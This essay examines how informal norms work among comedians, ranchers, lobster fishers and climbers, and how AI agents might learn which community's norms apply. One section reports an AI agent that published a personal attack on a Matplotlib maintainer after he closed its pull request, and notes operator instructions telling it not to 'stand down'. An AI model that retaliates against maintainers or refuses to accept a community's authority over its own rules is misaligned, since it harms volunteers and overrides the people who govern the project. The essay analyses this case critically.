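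A comedian who hears what sounds like his own joke in someone else's act normally raises it with them privately and explains how long he has been telling it. Often one of the two agrees to drop the joke, sometimes even though both believe they thought of it independently. If they can't agree, the aggrieved comedian may tell other comedians, urge clubs not to book the offender, and refuse to appear on the same bill. None of the nineteen comedians interviewed had taken part in or seen violence over a joke, though many had heard stories and some sympathised.

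Comedians prefer to keep disputes over stolen jokes among themselves. In February 2007, at a Los Angeles club, Joe Rogan publicly accused Carlos Mencia of stealing jokes, which Mencia denied. Pauly Shore agreed with Rogan about theft but thought people should generally keep such grievances private. His position resembles that of the Pikes Peak guidebook author who respected the local custom but opposed chopping bolts.

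### How the norms changed

Comedians once took each other's jokes freely. In vaudeville, the variety theatre of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, one North Dakota manager posted a list of about a hundred jokes that acts had already used in his theatre. According to the comedian George Burns, none of the performers told those jokes there, but they all copied them down to use at their next booking.

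Oliar and Sprigman think the norm against stealing jokes began to emerge in the early 1960s, and they offer several reasons. Once comedians appeared on radio and television, a thief could make a joke familiar to the whole country in one broadcast. The comedy clubs of the 1970s and 1980s put several comedians on one bill, so they heard each other's acts. Jokes also became more personal, which made a stolen one easier to recognise and harder to fit into another act. Oliar and Sprigman think the norm also encouraged this change in style.

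These causes are hard to separate using interviews and theatre history. *Of Coase and Comics, or, The Comedy of Copyright*, a response to their article, argues for looking beyond the comedians' norms to the entertainment market, particularly the market for record albums. The norm may also have changed since 2008, because comedians now work in a world of widespread social media, as Pham notes in *Standing Up for Stand-Up*.

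In Shasta County, a change in the law had little effect on how neighbours settled disputes over stray cattle. In 1973 the county board closed the range across 56 square miles around the hamlet of Round Mountain, which shifted legal responsibility for trespass damage to the cattle owners. Ellickson found no dispute that neighbours had settled differently because of the change. This fits Coase's prediction that the law wouldn't matter, but for the opposite reason. Coase assumed that neighbours know their rights and bargain over them at no cost, whereas neighbours in Shasta County ignored the law because it was expensive to learn and use.

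Residents still fought hard over where the range should be closed. In 1981 a newcomer who wanted to stop Ellis petitioned to close another 96 square miles. He and his allies collected 42 signatures, but a rival petition collected 146. The board sided with the larger group. Many residents believed a closure mattered most for road accidents involving cattle, although Ellickson says they exaggerated its effect. An outsider who followed only the petitions could easily have thought the majority was defending free grazing.

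The law still had some effect on behaviour. A county supervisor got Ellis to build three miles of roadside fence by threatening to support the closure. *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of Ellickson's later book, notes that he too suggests in places that the law affects informal order. Karsten, in *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, objects to Ellickson's starting point, arguing that models of people as rational economic actors are a flawed guide to how neighbours settle disputes.

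Acheson's lobster territories change when fishers set traps a little over the boundary and the neighbouring group fails to push them back. An old map could therefore be wrong even if nobody announced a change.

### Ostrom's design principles

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom asked why some arrangements like these last and others collapse. She studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries and forests. *The Drama of the Commons*, by Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, describes these as resources that many people can reach and that overuse can destroy. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) argued that users can create stable institutions of their own, as an alternative to privatisation or rules imposed by an outside authority. A common view had been that users would ruin such a resource without one of those two measures. Her cases included mountain meadows in Switzerland and Japan, water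 projects in California and the Philippines, and fisheries in Canada and Turkey. Some had lasted, while others were fragile or had failed.

She drew eight design principles from these cases, each a feature that the lasting institutions tended to share. The first is clear boundaries, so that users know who may take from the resource and where the resource ends. Without them, people who hold back may leave more for strangers. Maine's harbour territories have such boundaries, but a cliff on public land usually doesn't, since anyone can climb there.

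Another principle is that most of the people a rule affects can take part in changing it. They know the local conditions and notice when a rule has stopped working. Shasta County's residents could petition the board to change the law but had no comparable procedure for changing the custom.

Ostrom also found that lasting institutions use graduated sanctions, which start small and grow as offences become more serious or are repeated. A mild first penalty shows the offender that others are watching. It also allows for mistakes, whereas a heavy penalty might drive away someone who would have cooperated. The lobster fisher's half hitches work this way because they show the intruder that someone has noticed, without doing any harm.

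Users also need a quick and cheap way to settle disputes, because even a simple rule leaves room for honest disagreement. Comedians can talk a dispute over cheaply after the show, but they have no neutral person to decide the facts and nobody to hear an appeal. One comedian told Oliar and Sprigman that a publicised accusation had badly damaged his standing with other comedians, although he had a tape of himself telling the joke first.

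Larger systems usually also need nested levels, where small groups handle local matters within rules that wider bodies set. Maine moved in this direction in 1995, when a state law divided the coast into zones with elected councils of lobster fishers. Ostrom's remaining principles are that rules should suit local conditions, that the people who monitor use should answer to the users, and that governments should respect the users' right to organise.

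These principles fit some of the cases better than others. Repeating a joke doesn't use it up, although a single television appearance can make it worthless to the comedian who wrote it. The principles also concern whether an institution lasts, not whether it is fair. A harbour group might last for generations partly by excluding outsiders, and some surfers guard their waves similarly.

Carter and Weible applied the principles to Indian Creek, a Utah climbing area that a federal land agency and a climbers' organisation manage together. They visited the area, interviewed people involved, and found that its arrangements matched the principles moderately well. Interviewees disagreed about how far climbers complied with the rules. The sample was small, and only six people answered a follow-up question about one of the principles.

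Carter and Weible also found that an influential few helped people communicate and reach collective decisions about the rules. An area may have rules only because of such people, though the rules may not match what most climbers there think. Indian Creek has become harder to govern by reputation. Baker (2022) describes rapid growth in recreation in the region and reports that climbers now file lawsuits and help shape management plans.

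### What makes a norm easier or harder to learn

| | Climbers | Shasta County ranchers | Maine lobster fishers | Comedians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who counts** | People who climb there, with extra weight for locals and first ascensionists | Rural neighbours | Fishers whom a harbour group accepts | Working comedians |
| **Where it is recorded** | Partly in guidebooks, forums and local policies | Nowhere | In members' memories | In outline, in manuals |
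| **How sanctions escalate** | Criticism, then boycotts or chopping | Gossip, then harm to cattle; lawsuits are a rare last step | Tampering with traps, then cutting them loose | A private talk, then lost reputation and work |
| **How it changes** | Open disputes and threats to access | Little sign of change, even when the law changed | Pressure at the boundaries | New venues, media and styles of comedy |
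| **Likely mistake** | Taking existing bolts as permission to add more | Taking open range as permission to graze anywhere | Taking a licence as access to the whole coast | Taking new wording as a new joke |

The comedians' ownership rule is easier to learn because it is crude. Oliar and Sprigman explain that a joke can have only one owner because other comedians must be able to spot a theft from their seats. If two people could share a joke, anyone who heard both tell it would have to find out whether they had an agreement, and most wouldn't bother. A norm is harder to learn when it depends on something nobody can see, such as a route developer's reason for smoothing a hold at Tensleep Canyon. The ranchers' tally of favours is hard to learn for a similar reason. Two neighbours may respond very differently to the same stray cow because one still owes its owner for help with a fence.

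Secrecy also makes norms harder to learn. A fisher who finds a cut line may not know who cut it or which boundary he crossed, and the people who could tell him would be admitting to a crime. When enforcement is uneven, an outsider can learn the wrong rule. Comedians told Oliar and Sprigman that sanctions often fail when the thief is more popular than the victim, because some clubs would rather fill seats than enforce the norm. Someone who inferred the norm from who gets booked might conclude that stealing jokes is acceptable.

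Newcomers learn most easily when members tell them about a mistake while it is still easy to fix. A ranchette owner whose horse gets into a neighbour's field will probably get a phone call and can learn from it what the neighbour expects. A climber who drills a bolt in the wrong place may hear nothing until someone has removed the bolt, and the hole is permanent.

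## What has happened when AI agents entered self-governing communities?

Volunteers run many open-source software projects, and a small group of maintainers decides which changes to accept. Anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request on a site such as GitHub, and a maintainer then merges it into the code or closes it. Closing a pull request is a low-effort way to correct someone, much like the phone call about a stray horse in Shasta County. In February 2026, a maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, closed an AI agent's pull request. The agent then published an attack on the maintainer.

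### The Matplotlib dispute

The agent, MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its own through ordinary computer tools. On 10 February it opened a pull request, and Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* preserves the first lines. The change replaced one way of combining arrays of numbers with another, making the operation 24 or 36 per cent faster, depending on the case.

The task came from Matplotlib's public list of issues, where it was labeled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, had found the possible speed-up himself. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that he spent longer describing and benchmarking it than writing the code would have taken. He deliberately left the task undone, though it looked like an oversight, so that a new programmer could learn how to contribute.

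Shambaugh saw from the account's website that it belonged to an AI agent, and closed the pull request because the issue was for human contributors. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it from the pull request. *WTF*, Mossdorf's report for the German technology site heise, quotes the agent's main complaint, which was that Shambaugh had once contributed a 25 per cent speed-up, while Matplotlib had turned away the agent's 36 per cent speed-up because it came from an AI. The 36 per cent figure came from Shambaugh's own benchmarks.

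### What the agent could have read

Matplotlib expected a human to take responsibility for every contribution and kept good first issues for people who were learning, but it had written down only part of this. A copy of its *Contributing guide* archived before the dispute tells contributors not to post language-model output as comments, and to make sure they understand their changes and can explain them. It describes good first issues as particularly suited to new contributors but doesn't reserve them for humans, and it has no rule about agents. Shambaugh told the agent that the community had been entirely human until a few weeks earlier, and that its norms were based on that.

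The agent still had enough information to stop. All of its comments were language-model output, so it could not join a discussion without breaking the rule on comments. The agent also had to copy Matplotlib's code to change it, and the guide is one of the files in that code. Shambaugh added that the comments on the issue explained why the project was not accepting AI contributions there. Larson (2026) calls the policy clear. That is fair for the rule about human responsibility, but less so for good first issues, where the agent needed to read the discussion.

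The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator shared the agent's SOUL.md, the personality file that an OpenClaw agent reads at the start of each session. It contained instructions to read the documentation and check the context before asking for help. It also contained the line "Don't stand down" and a warning not to let humans bully or intimidate the agent. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually told it to reply without asking.

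It isn't certain that the agent acted alone. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that it wrote the attack without the operator's direction or approval, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human was only pretending to be an agent. His evidence includes GitHub activity showing that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. But the operator is anonymous, and nobody outside has seen the agent's full logs. If the operator did direct the attack, the case is mostly about a person who ignored a community's norms and used an agent to do it.

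### How members responded

Shambaugh answered the agent politely and explained the policy. He wrote that publicly accusing a maintainer of prejudice was inappropriate whether or not a written rule covered it, and that such an attack would normally lead to an immediate ban. He did not impose one because nothing like this had happened before. He said whoever deployed the agent was responsible for its conduct. He also asked AI agents not to lobby the project about its AI policy, which the maintainers were still debating among themselves.

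Tim Hoffmann, another core member, explained that the project treated agents differently because they "change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code" (quoted in Fuqua, *The Agentic Smack-Down*). An agent can produce pull requests almost without limit, but a few volunteers still have to read each one.

People outside the project were more divided. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. jmason.ie (2026) questioned the complaint's assumption that a project must accept any contribution it receives. An AI system that tried to learn Matplotlib's norm from the wider argument would have given a lot of weight to people who had never reviewed a pull request there.

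The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and machine-dependent to merge, whoever had submitted it. One reader of Shambaugh's blog replied that Shambaugh could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the code on those grounds. That might have worked once, but it would have given the next agent no reason to leave a "good first issue" alone.

The agent published an apology dated 11 February, which is preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*. In it, the agent acknowledged that maintainers set boundaries for good reasons and promised to do better about reading project policies before contributing. The apology is weak evidence that the agent had learned the norm, because its advice to ask for clarification when a decision feels wrong closely follows what Shambaugh had just told the agent. After the apology, the agent kept submitting code to other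 projects, and the attack stayed online.

### How Matplotlib rewrote its rule

Matplotlib's written rule became stricter in stages. The guide released with Matplotlib 3.10.7 has the mildest wording, though the development version of the guide was already stricter by then. An agent that consulted the released guide would have found an accurate but weaker version of the rule.

| Version of the guide | AI-written comments | Bots and agents |
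|---|---|---|
| Shipped with release 3.10.7 | "Be wary of posting" them | No rule |
| Development version stored before the dispute | Forbidden | No rule |
| Wording that another project copied on 23 February 2026 | Forbidden | Forbidden to post AI-generated content to issues or pull requests |
| Later development version | Help with translation and proofreading allowed | Forbidden to interact with the project directly |

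The ban on agents may have been a response to MJ Rathbun, or the maintainers may have added it shortly before. Under Matplotlib's later guide, maintainers also close AI-generated pull requests on good first issues. On its pull request form, Matplotlib asks contributors to disclose any use of AI. The guide is more lenient with people, who may now use AI to translate or proofread a comment as long as the wording stays close to the original.

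Other projects borrowed the rule and argued about it again. Golin (2026) called a vote on adopting Matplotlib's policy almost word for word at Apache NuttX, an operating system for small devices. Another member thought the ban on agents went too far. He gave the example of a human who writes the code and uses AI to describe it for reviewers, perhaps because English is not their first language. He saw letting an agent submit the code as the natural next step. Golin accepted the help with language but not the automatic submission, because no human would be involved in it.

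### Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text

Wikipedia's volunteer editors also arrived at a strict rule in stages. They settle policy in public discussions, and the person who closes a discussion weighs the arguments as well as the number of supporters. An attempt in 2023 to adopt a general policy on language models failed. In August 2025 editors agreed on a much narrower rule that lets administrators delete a page without the usual week of discussion if the page shows that nobody checked a model's output. Typical signs are a sentence addressed to the person who prompted the model, or references to works that don't exist.

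The main argument for fast deletion, as at Matplotlib, was about labour, since a model can write an article in seconds and a volunteer may need hours to check its sources. A broader rule would be difficult mainly because editors cannot reliably recognise AI text and may accuse people whose own writing resembles it. The August rule avoids most of that problem, but it misses anyone who deletes the obvious traces.

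In November 2025, editors adopted a guideline against using language models to generate new articles from scratch. The guideline left open whether editors could use them to expand existing articles. In March 2026, editors replaced it with a wider ban on using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with exceptions for basic copyediting of an editor's own writing and for translation.

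Autonomous agents on Wikipedia are also covered by a rule that long predates language models: the operator of an automated account must get approval before the account edits. Operators therefore have an obvious first step, which Matplotlib's guide did not offer before the dispute.

### Neighbouring projects with opposite rules

Projects that share a programming language, a website and even some contributors can treat the same pull request differently. Suppose a first-time contributor has an AI model write a correct fix for a "good first issue", checks it and submits it. The Carpentries, which teaches computing skills, would reject the fix under its *Generative AI Contributions Policy* because people learn through practice and feedback, which an AI-generated solution bypasses. Under Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools*, maintainers may close contributions that are not useful or productive,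 whether or not AI was involved, so a useful fix would have a good chance of being accepted.

Wagtail, a project that makes software for managing websites, accepts in its *Guidance for AI-led contributions* that contributors will bring their preferred AI tools, but its maintainers warn that they may discourage or forbid some uses later. SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, instead asks contributors to declare how they used AI. In *Proposal for SciPy to adopt the same AI policy as SymPy*, a participant reports that in roughly the first week of that rule, most pull requests included some statement about AI. The participant adds that nobody had denied using AI when all the code was clearly AI-generated, but contributors often understated how much they had used it.

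Contributors to SciPy, a library for scientific computing, had the same disagreement within one project. In *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy by disallowing writing code using AI*, Jake suggested barring first-time contributors from submitting AI-written code, but worried that this might put off valuable newcomers. Someone replied that the real problem was low-effort work, which experienced contributors can also produce and which doesn't require AI. They preferred the policy at scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, which covers automated tools in general.

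Copyright is a separate worry because a model may reproduce someone else's code. In *A policy on generative AI assisted contributions*, one participant argued that a project must decide whether to allow AI-generated code at all before it can define responsible use. Another wanted contributors to take full responsibility for copyright, and so to avoid AI except for trivial changes.

Strict bans may also make the norm harder to enforce. In *AI/LLM discussion thread*, erentar2002 (2026) would normally favour banning language models entirely, but fears that people would keep using them secretly. MJ Rathbun was easy to catch because its website described it as an AI agent. If maintainers punish only the agents that identify themselves, operators have a reason to stop labelling them.

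These differences reflect what each project is trying to protect. A project that wants to train newcomers loses a chance to do so when an agent solves a beginner's task, even perfectly, while a project that mainly wants working code may lose nothing. An agent that follows the norms it learned at one project could therefore offend people at another.

### Files that tell agents the rules

Contribution guides are written for people, and an agent has to look for them. Many projects now also keep an AGENTS.md file alongside their code, which many coding agents read before they start work. It usually lists the commands that build and test the software and the conventions for writing code. In the SciPy thread, a participant said choosing such files and commands was related to AI policy but separate from it. An agent could follow the file exactly and still submit work to a project that doesn't accept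 agents.

A project's guidelines can forbid agents from opening pull requests, and an agent that reads them should then know the rule. The reasons behind the rule are harder to include. Matplotlib's old guide covered good first issues at some length, but readers could see that a fast, competent agent was the wrong contributor for those issues only if they knew why maintainers leave easy work undone. Projects are also unlikely to list every improper response to a rejection. Shambaugh expected contributors to know not to respond with a personal attack.

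An agent may also have instructions from more than one source. Matplotlib's maintainers wrote the contribution guide, while the operator and perhaps the agent itself wrote SOUL.md, which included an invitation for the agent to update it. The operator did not know when the line about not standing down was added. Maintainers control only their own project's files and cannot see whether an agent has other instructions that conflict with them.

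Stating a rule doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. In the NormGym experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 9 per cent of episodes even when researchers told it the rule, though some of those failures may have been unfinished tasks rather than broken rules. The test doesn't show how often an agent would obey a maintainer whose rule blocked the work its operator had asked for.

MJ Rathbun's two offences differ in whether the agent knew the rule. When it submitted the code, it may not have known that the issue was off limits. Better instructions, or a habit of reading the discussion first, could have prevented that mistake. By the time it published the attack, Shambaugh had told it the rule, and the agent argued in its post that the rule was unjust. In this harder case, the agent knew the norm but did not accept the maintainers' authority to set it. An agent is free to disagree with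 a rule, and asking for an explanation in the thread would have stayed within the community's standards.

Answers on SymPy's form can similarly show which of the two kinds of failure occurred. A contributor who never mentions AI may have missed the request for disclosure, but one who reports using AI only for review, when a model wrote most of the code, has seen the request and answered misleadingly. Clearer wording would help the first contributor much more than the second.

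### Norms in a forum of AI agents

MJ Rathbun's operator said the agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit where AI agents post and humans are only supposed to watch. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected the activity of about 148,000 agents there from 27 January to 28 February 2026. They took the 189 communities with at least 100 posts, grouped similar posts, and asked a language model whether the posts at the centre of each group followed a clear norm. The model found at least one such group in 130 communities, or 69 per cent.

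Many of those patterns may be habits. In Bicchieri's terms, a recurring type of post is evidence of what members do, but little evidence that they think others ought to do it. Feng and colleagues checked the model's labels against posts from a token-trading scheme called mbc-20, which all carry a recognisable piece of code. The labels matched almost perfectly, which shows that the model could recognise mbc-20 posts, but not that the other patterns were norms.

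The same scheme gives better evidence about enforcement. It accounted for 57 per cent of posts in the dataset, excluding comments, and agents published more than 356,000 of the scheme's posts on 9 February alone. In communities with no connection to such trading, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed this flood of posts. Of these, 305 complained about it, 217 of them openly, and the other 581 mentioned the scheme without judging it. Some of the complaints came from communities that the flood had never reached.

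Those complaints are sanctions in the broad sense, since they criticise behaviour in front of other members. The study doesn't show that they made any agent stop, and an agent can produce a complaint about spam by imitating the many human complaints in its training data. It is also unclear how much of the forum's activity came from agents. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study estimating that humans posing as bots produced 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook.

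## How can an AI tell whose norms apply?

MJ Rathbun knew which project it was dealing with and who made the decisions there, but both are unclear for the visitor who wants to add a bolt. Before her assistant can look up a norm, it has to work out which group's norm it needs and who in that group can say what the norm is.

### Why groups come to need a decider

*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) models a community without police, where wrongdoers are deterred only if ordinary members punish them together. Punishing burdens the punisher and rarely works if one person does it alone, so people join in only when they expect others to.

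Suppose ten regulars at a cliff can drive out an offender only if seven of them refuse to climb with him, and each one who refuses loses a partner for the weekend. If all ten object to adding bolts to an existing route, each can expect the others to join the boycott, and it holds. If five object to adding bolts and the other five object to removing them, neither act draws seven boycotters. Anyone can then add or remove bolts without much risk, even though all ten regulars are willing to punish offenders.

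Members of a community need to classify behaviour in the same way, and to know that the others do. A classification institution is whatever gives them this shared classification. It doesn't need its own enforcers. Medieval Iceland, Gold Rush California and the merchant guilds of medieval Europe all kept order without a central enforcer.

In a small group, newcomers can often learn the norms from custom alone, by seeing which tempting acts people avoid and what happens to somebody who doesn't avoid them. Small foraging bands usually have no formal leader, and their members settle much of this by talking. When they mock someone for behaving badly, they both let him know he has done wrong and punish him for it.

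Custom works less well as a group grows. Members come from more varied backgrounds and do more kinds of things, so they meet more cases that custom doesn't cover and disagree about more of the cases it does. Hadfield calls the result a demand for law, meaning a demand for an identifiable person or body that can settle such cases for everyone. American climbing looks like an example, because its old customs didn't cover sport climbers who drilled bolt holes on rappel.

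Such a decider depends on volunteers to enforce its rulings. Hadfield and Weingast argue that volunteers will keep doing this only if the rulings are stable, general and clear, and the decider's reasoning is impersonal and impartial. Legal philosophers attribute similar features to the rule of law, usually because they think them just. In the model, these features matter because people stop punishing together without them. A trusted decider can also change a rule without causing disorder, as when a legislature makes seat belts compulsory and most drivers soon adjust.

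The board of the Pikes Peak Climbers Alliance was easy to identify, but Saren, one of the two men cutting bolts there, rejected its reasoning. An AI system that looked only for an official-looking body would have found the board without learning whether the climbers on both sides accepted its decisions.

*Normative Modules* (2024) tested whether AI agents can tell which institution's norms a group follows, if any. It placed language-model agents among simpler, pre-programmed agents in an environment where one or more institutions announced norms. Some of the language-model agents had an extra component for reasoning about institutions and others' behavior. These agents were quicker to identify the institution the group followed than those without the component. When the group disregarded the only institution, they were also better at ignoring it and copying the group.

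This is encouraging for cases where an organisation publishes a code that nobody follows. But the researchers had programmed the background agents to follow an established pattern, so there was always a right answer. On Pikes Peak, the board and the men cutting bolts followed different patterns, and an observer could have copied either.

### Asking an institution directly

An AI system can't easily sit in on the conversations where people learn a custom. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell therefore propose new bodies it could consult, called Model Specification Institutions. Each would bring together people from a community, perhaps as a citizens' assembly, an expert panel or a jury, to write and update a document setting out acceptable behaviour for AI systems. The institution would also publish example cases for training and run an online service that an agent could query during a task.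 For a hard case, the service might refer the question to a human jury, or predict the jury's answer using a method that the institution regularly checked against real verdicts.

One of their examples is an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. A local politician sends a message urging the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed the politician's re-election. A retailers' trade association could have set up an institution whose document commits members' agents to resisting political pressure, and that general statement might be enough to deal with the message. It would help less if the politician accused the supplier of unfair labour practices, because the right response might depend on whether a court had ruled on the accusation. The agent would then need the example cases or the jury.

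AI companies already ask members of the public what their models should do, but the companies choose whom to ask. Under this proposal, democratic procedures would determine who serves, much as the law determines how courts select jurors.

A climbing version could answer some of the visitor's questions well. Her assistant could learn from it that climbers in the area drill by hand, or that a first ascensionist wants to hear from anyone who plans to work on the route. The question of the extra bolt is harder because someone would have to choose the jury. On Pikes Peak, that would have meant deciding how many seats to give newcomers, old hands and the people cutting bolts. Climbers who can't agree about the bolt may not agree about the jury either, and the verdict would settle the question only for those who already accept the jury.

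Retailers who dislike their association's document could stay out and keep choosing their own suppliers. Climbers can't opt out this way because they share the rock, so any bolt that one group's institution approves is there for everybody.

A higher authority could decide which body has the final say. Similarly, under the US constitution, religious groups may shun members who dress immodestly but may not abuse children. On public land, the agency that manages the cliff could recognise one organisation's process. The Forest Service's draft for Tensleep Canyon goes partway by referring developers to the local coalition's document. The visitor's assistant would then know where to ask, though climbers who lost the argument might still remove the bolt.

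### Broad norms and local ones

Even a decision-maker everyone accepts has authority over only some questions. For example, Reddit, a discussion site divided into forums called subreddits, has rules for all users, and volunteer moderators enforce additional rules within each subreddit.

For *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Chandrasekharan and colleagues collected 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 popular subreddits over ten months in 2016 and 2017. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier, a program that predicts whether the moderators there would remove a given comment. They then ran removed comments through the other subreddits' classifiers and read samples to see why the comments were objectionable. Nearly every classifier predicted removal for some kinds of comment, such as racist abuse and personal attacks. The researchers called the norms against such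 comments macro norms. Meso norms were shared by groups of subreddits, and micro norms were particular to individual subreddits.

The data are a decade old, so the study is a poor guide to what Reddit's moderators remove today. The method is still useful for estimating how far a norm extends. An assistant could ask how many other climbing areas would object to the same act. It would probably find wide agreement against drilling new pockets and much less about bolts.

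How widely people share a norm doesn't show who has authority over it. A hundred subreddits might each decide to ban insults even if no one could order them to. Content removals also reflect moderators' decisions, which other members may dislike.

### From federal law to a single route

A climber in the United States may have to consider federal law, the land manager's rules, the positions of national climbing bodies, and the customs of the area, the cliff and the route. These layers resemble Ostrom's nested levels, except that nobody designed the climbing layers to fit together.

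Congress changed federal law on wilderness climbing in January 2025 through the EXPLORE Act. *Coalition Comments on Proposed NPS Wilderness Climbing Policy* (Coalition to Protect America's National Parks, 2026) quotes the statute, which recognises climbing as an appropriate use of federally designated wilderness, including "the use, placement, and maintenance of fixed anchors" (bolts and other safety gear that climbers leave in the rock). The statute also protects the continued use and maintenance of routes that existed on 4 January 2025. It does not expressly allow anyone to add bolts to those routes, and it leaves any requirements for placing new anchors to the agencies.

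The agencies had 18 months to issue guidance. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Begins Nationwide Review of Rock Climbing Management and Wilderness Study Area* (2026) announced draft guidance from three of them on 10 June 2026, and the Department of Agriculture's Forest Service published its own draft that month. All four were still collecting comments when the deadline passed in early July. The last comment periods closed on 14 August, and none of the agencies appears to have issued a final version by early December.

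These drafts reverse an earlier approach. Access Fund's *Federal Draft Climbing Management Guidance FAQ* says that the 2023 proposals, which the agencies have withdrawn, treated fixed anchors in wilderness as prohibited installations by default. It estimates that they would have affected more than 50,000 routes in 28 states. The new drafts generally accept small safety anchors but differ on what a climber must do before placing one.

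| Agency | Where the draft applies | What it would mean for a new bolt |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Land Management | Designated wilderness | No prior approval if the bolt meets limits for "casual use" |
| National Park Service | Mainly wilderness in national parks | A special use permit by default, which a park may waive |
| Forest Service | Wilderness and other national forest land | Restrained, safety-based bolts allowed; convenience bolting in wilderness discouraged |
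| Fish and Wildlife Service | National wildlife refuges | Possible only where the refuge has found climbing appropriate and compatible with its purposes |

The Bureau of Land Management's notice in the Federal Register (2026) covers only wilderness, so it does not apply to the bureau's many cliffs elsewhere. The Forest Service proposal covers land both inside and outside wilderness. So an assistant that knew only that the cliff was "on public land" could not tell which draft to read, or whether any of them applied.

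As Access Fund summarises the bureau's draft, casual use means placing fewer than five anchors by hand, more than 100 feet from any "human-placed object". The group wants the bureau to define that phrase. If it includes old bolts, the visitor's new bolt could qualify only if the old bolts on either side were more than 200 feet apart. If it means things like roads and buildings, the new bolt might need no permission.

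Access Fund advocates for climbers, so an assistant should check its summaries against the original documents. It says the 2023 proposals would have prohibited every existing bolt in wilderness until a review decided whether the bolt could stay. But the Forest Service wrote in its 2023 Federal Register text that existing anchors "may be retained" until the review was complete. Climbers had good reason to worry about the review's outcome, but an assistant that repeated the summary would have told them that bolts they could still use were already forbidden.

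The official text can also be more permissive than the norm. The Park Service's draft would let parks authorise power drills in wilderness after a formal review. The Coalition to Protect America's National Parks, whose members are current and former park staff and volunteers, argues that the Wilderness Act forbids this and that the review is meant for the agency's own work. It also quotes the Access Fund's director, who told Congress in 2023 that federal agencies strictly prohibit power drills in wilderness and that the labour of drilling by hand naturally limits the number of bolts. Wilderness advocates and climbers still disagree about other things. *The conflict over permanent climbing anchors in wilderness* (Peterson, 2026) reports that some wilderness advocates expect permanent anchors to bring crowds, while climbers regard them as basic safety. But an assistant that read only the Park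 Service's draft would miss how widely people accept hand drilling as the limit.

National and international climbing bodies can advise, but they don't control individual cliffs. The UIAA says local communities should take precedence in deciding how to treat their climbs. Its examples of harm include creating sport routes where traditional climbing is the norm, and using metal gear where custom allows only soft protection, such as knotted slings. The same list item rules out defacing the rock by "chopping or adding holds". The UIAA doesn't explain what should happen if a local community approves of added holds. It may think no community has the authority to approve them, or it may not have expected one to.

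Customs can also differ between routes in the same area. Franz (2026), in *The Art of Progress*, describes a growing movement to add bolts to old routes in Tuolumne Meadows, in Yosemite. Many of the first climbers there used little or no protection. Their routes now stay empty while better-protected ones are crowded, and some climbers think this wastes good rock. Franz would still like some of the dangerous routes to stay as they are, including the Bachar-Yerian, where John Bachar hand-drilled only a few bolts on each pitch.

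Permission for an act like drilling a climbing anchor doesn't carry over from one level of rules to the next. The statute may allow fixed anchors in wilderness while a particular park requires a permit, and a climber with the permit may still offend the people who climb there.

### When people dispute who is local

The UIAA's principle helps only if people agree on who the local climbers are. They didn't agree about Cerro Torre, a granite tower in Patagonia. In 1970 the Italian climber Cesare Maestri used a petrol-powered compressor to drill hundreds of bolts into its south-east ridge. In January 2012 Hayden Kennedy, an American, and Jason Kruk, a Canadian, climbed the ridge without relying on Maestri's bolts for progress, and removed more than a hundred of them on the way down. Police in El Chaltén, the Argentine town where most climbers stay, briefly detained them.

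Climbers had reportedly met in El Chaltén in 2007 and voted to leave the bolts in place. The town fills with foreign climbers each season, so the result of such a vote could depend on who was there that week. Argentine climbers could claim priority because they live nearest. Foreigners who return every year may know the mountain better than most residents. Maestri had the usual claim of a first ascensionist. Kennedy and Kruk could answer that a mountain of worldwide importance doesn't belong to any town. None of these claims is absurd, and each defines a different group whose norm an AI could look up.

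Something similar can happen when visitors maintain routes. In 2026 Daniel Gebel and Dörte Pietron re-bolted Mora Mora, a 700-metre route in Madagascar, along with other classic climbs there. Climbers on a route that long have obvious reasons to want sound bolts, but Franz uses the case to ask whom a route is for and what type of climber its developers should have in mind. "Local" could mean the people who live below the wall, many of whom may never climb it, or the people who climb the route, most of whom may live on other continents. An AI that searched in English or German for opinions about Mora Mora would find mainly those of the climbers.

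At Devils Tower in Wyoming, the strongest claim competing with the climbers' comes from Native nations. More than twenty have ties to the tower, which many of them call Bear Lodge, and some hold ceremonies there in June. In its 1995 climbing plan, the National Park Service asks climbers to voluntarily stay off the tower that month. The agency had also planned to stop commercial guiding in June, but dropped that part after climbing guides and others sued.

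The same plan doesn't allow new bolts, so the visitor's question would be easy to answer there. If she asked about climbing an existing route in June, an assistant that checked only the law would tell her that she may. One that consulted climbers would find that many stay away in June and some don't. Neither answer would include what the Native nations want. Their claim doesn't depend on belonging to the climbing community, so a vote among climbers could not settle it.

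### Working through the visitor's question

An assistant could work through the visitor's question in a fixed order, starting with the place. It needs to know the cliff's name, which agency manages it, and whether it is in designated wilderness, all of which it can usually find on a map. If it isn't sure, it should ask her, because two cliffs an hour apart may have different managers and very different customs.

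The assistant should next identify the activity, and here she is asking about two. Replacing the rusted bolts one for one is maintenance, which the 2025 statute protects on existing wilderness routes and most climbers welcome. Adding a bolt is a separate question. The assistant should also ask what kind of drill she has and why she wants the bolt. The Forest Service and Bureau of Land Management drafts make exceptions for emergencies, so a climber trying to get down in a storm is in a different position from one planning a weekend project.

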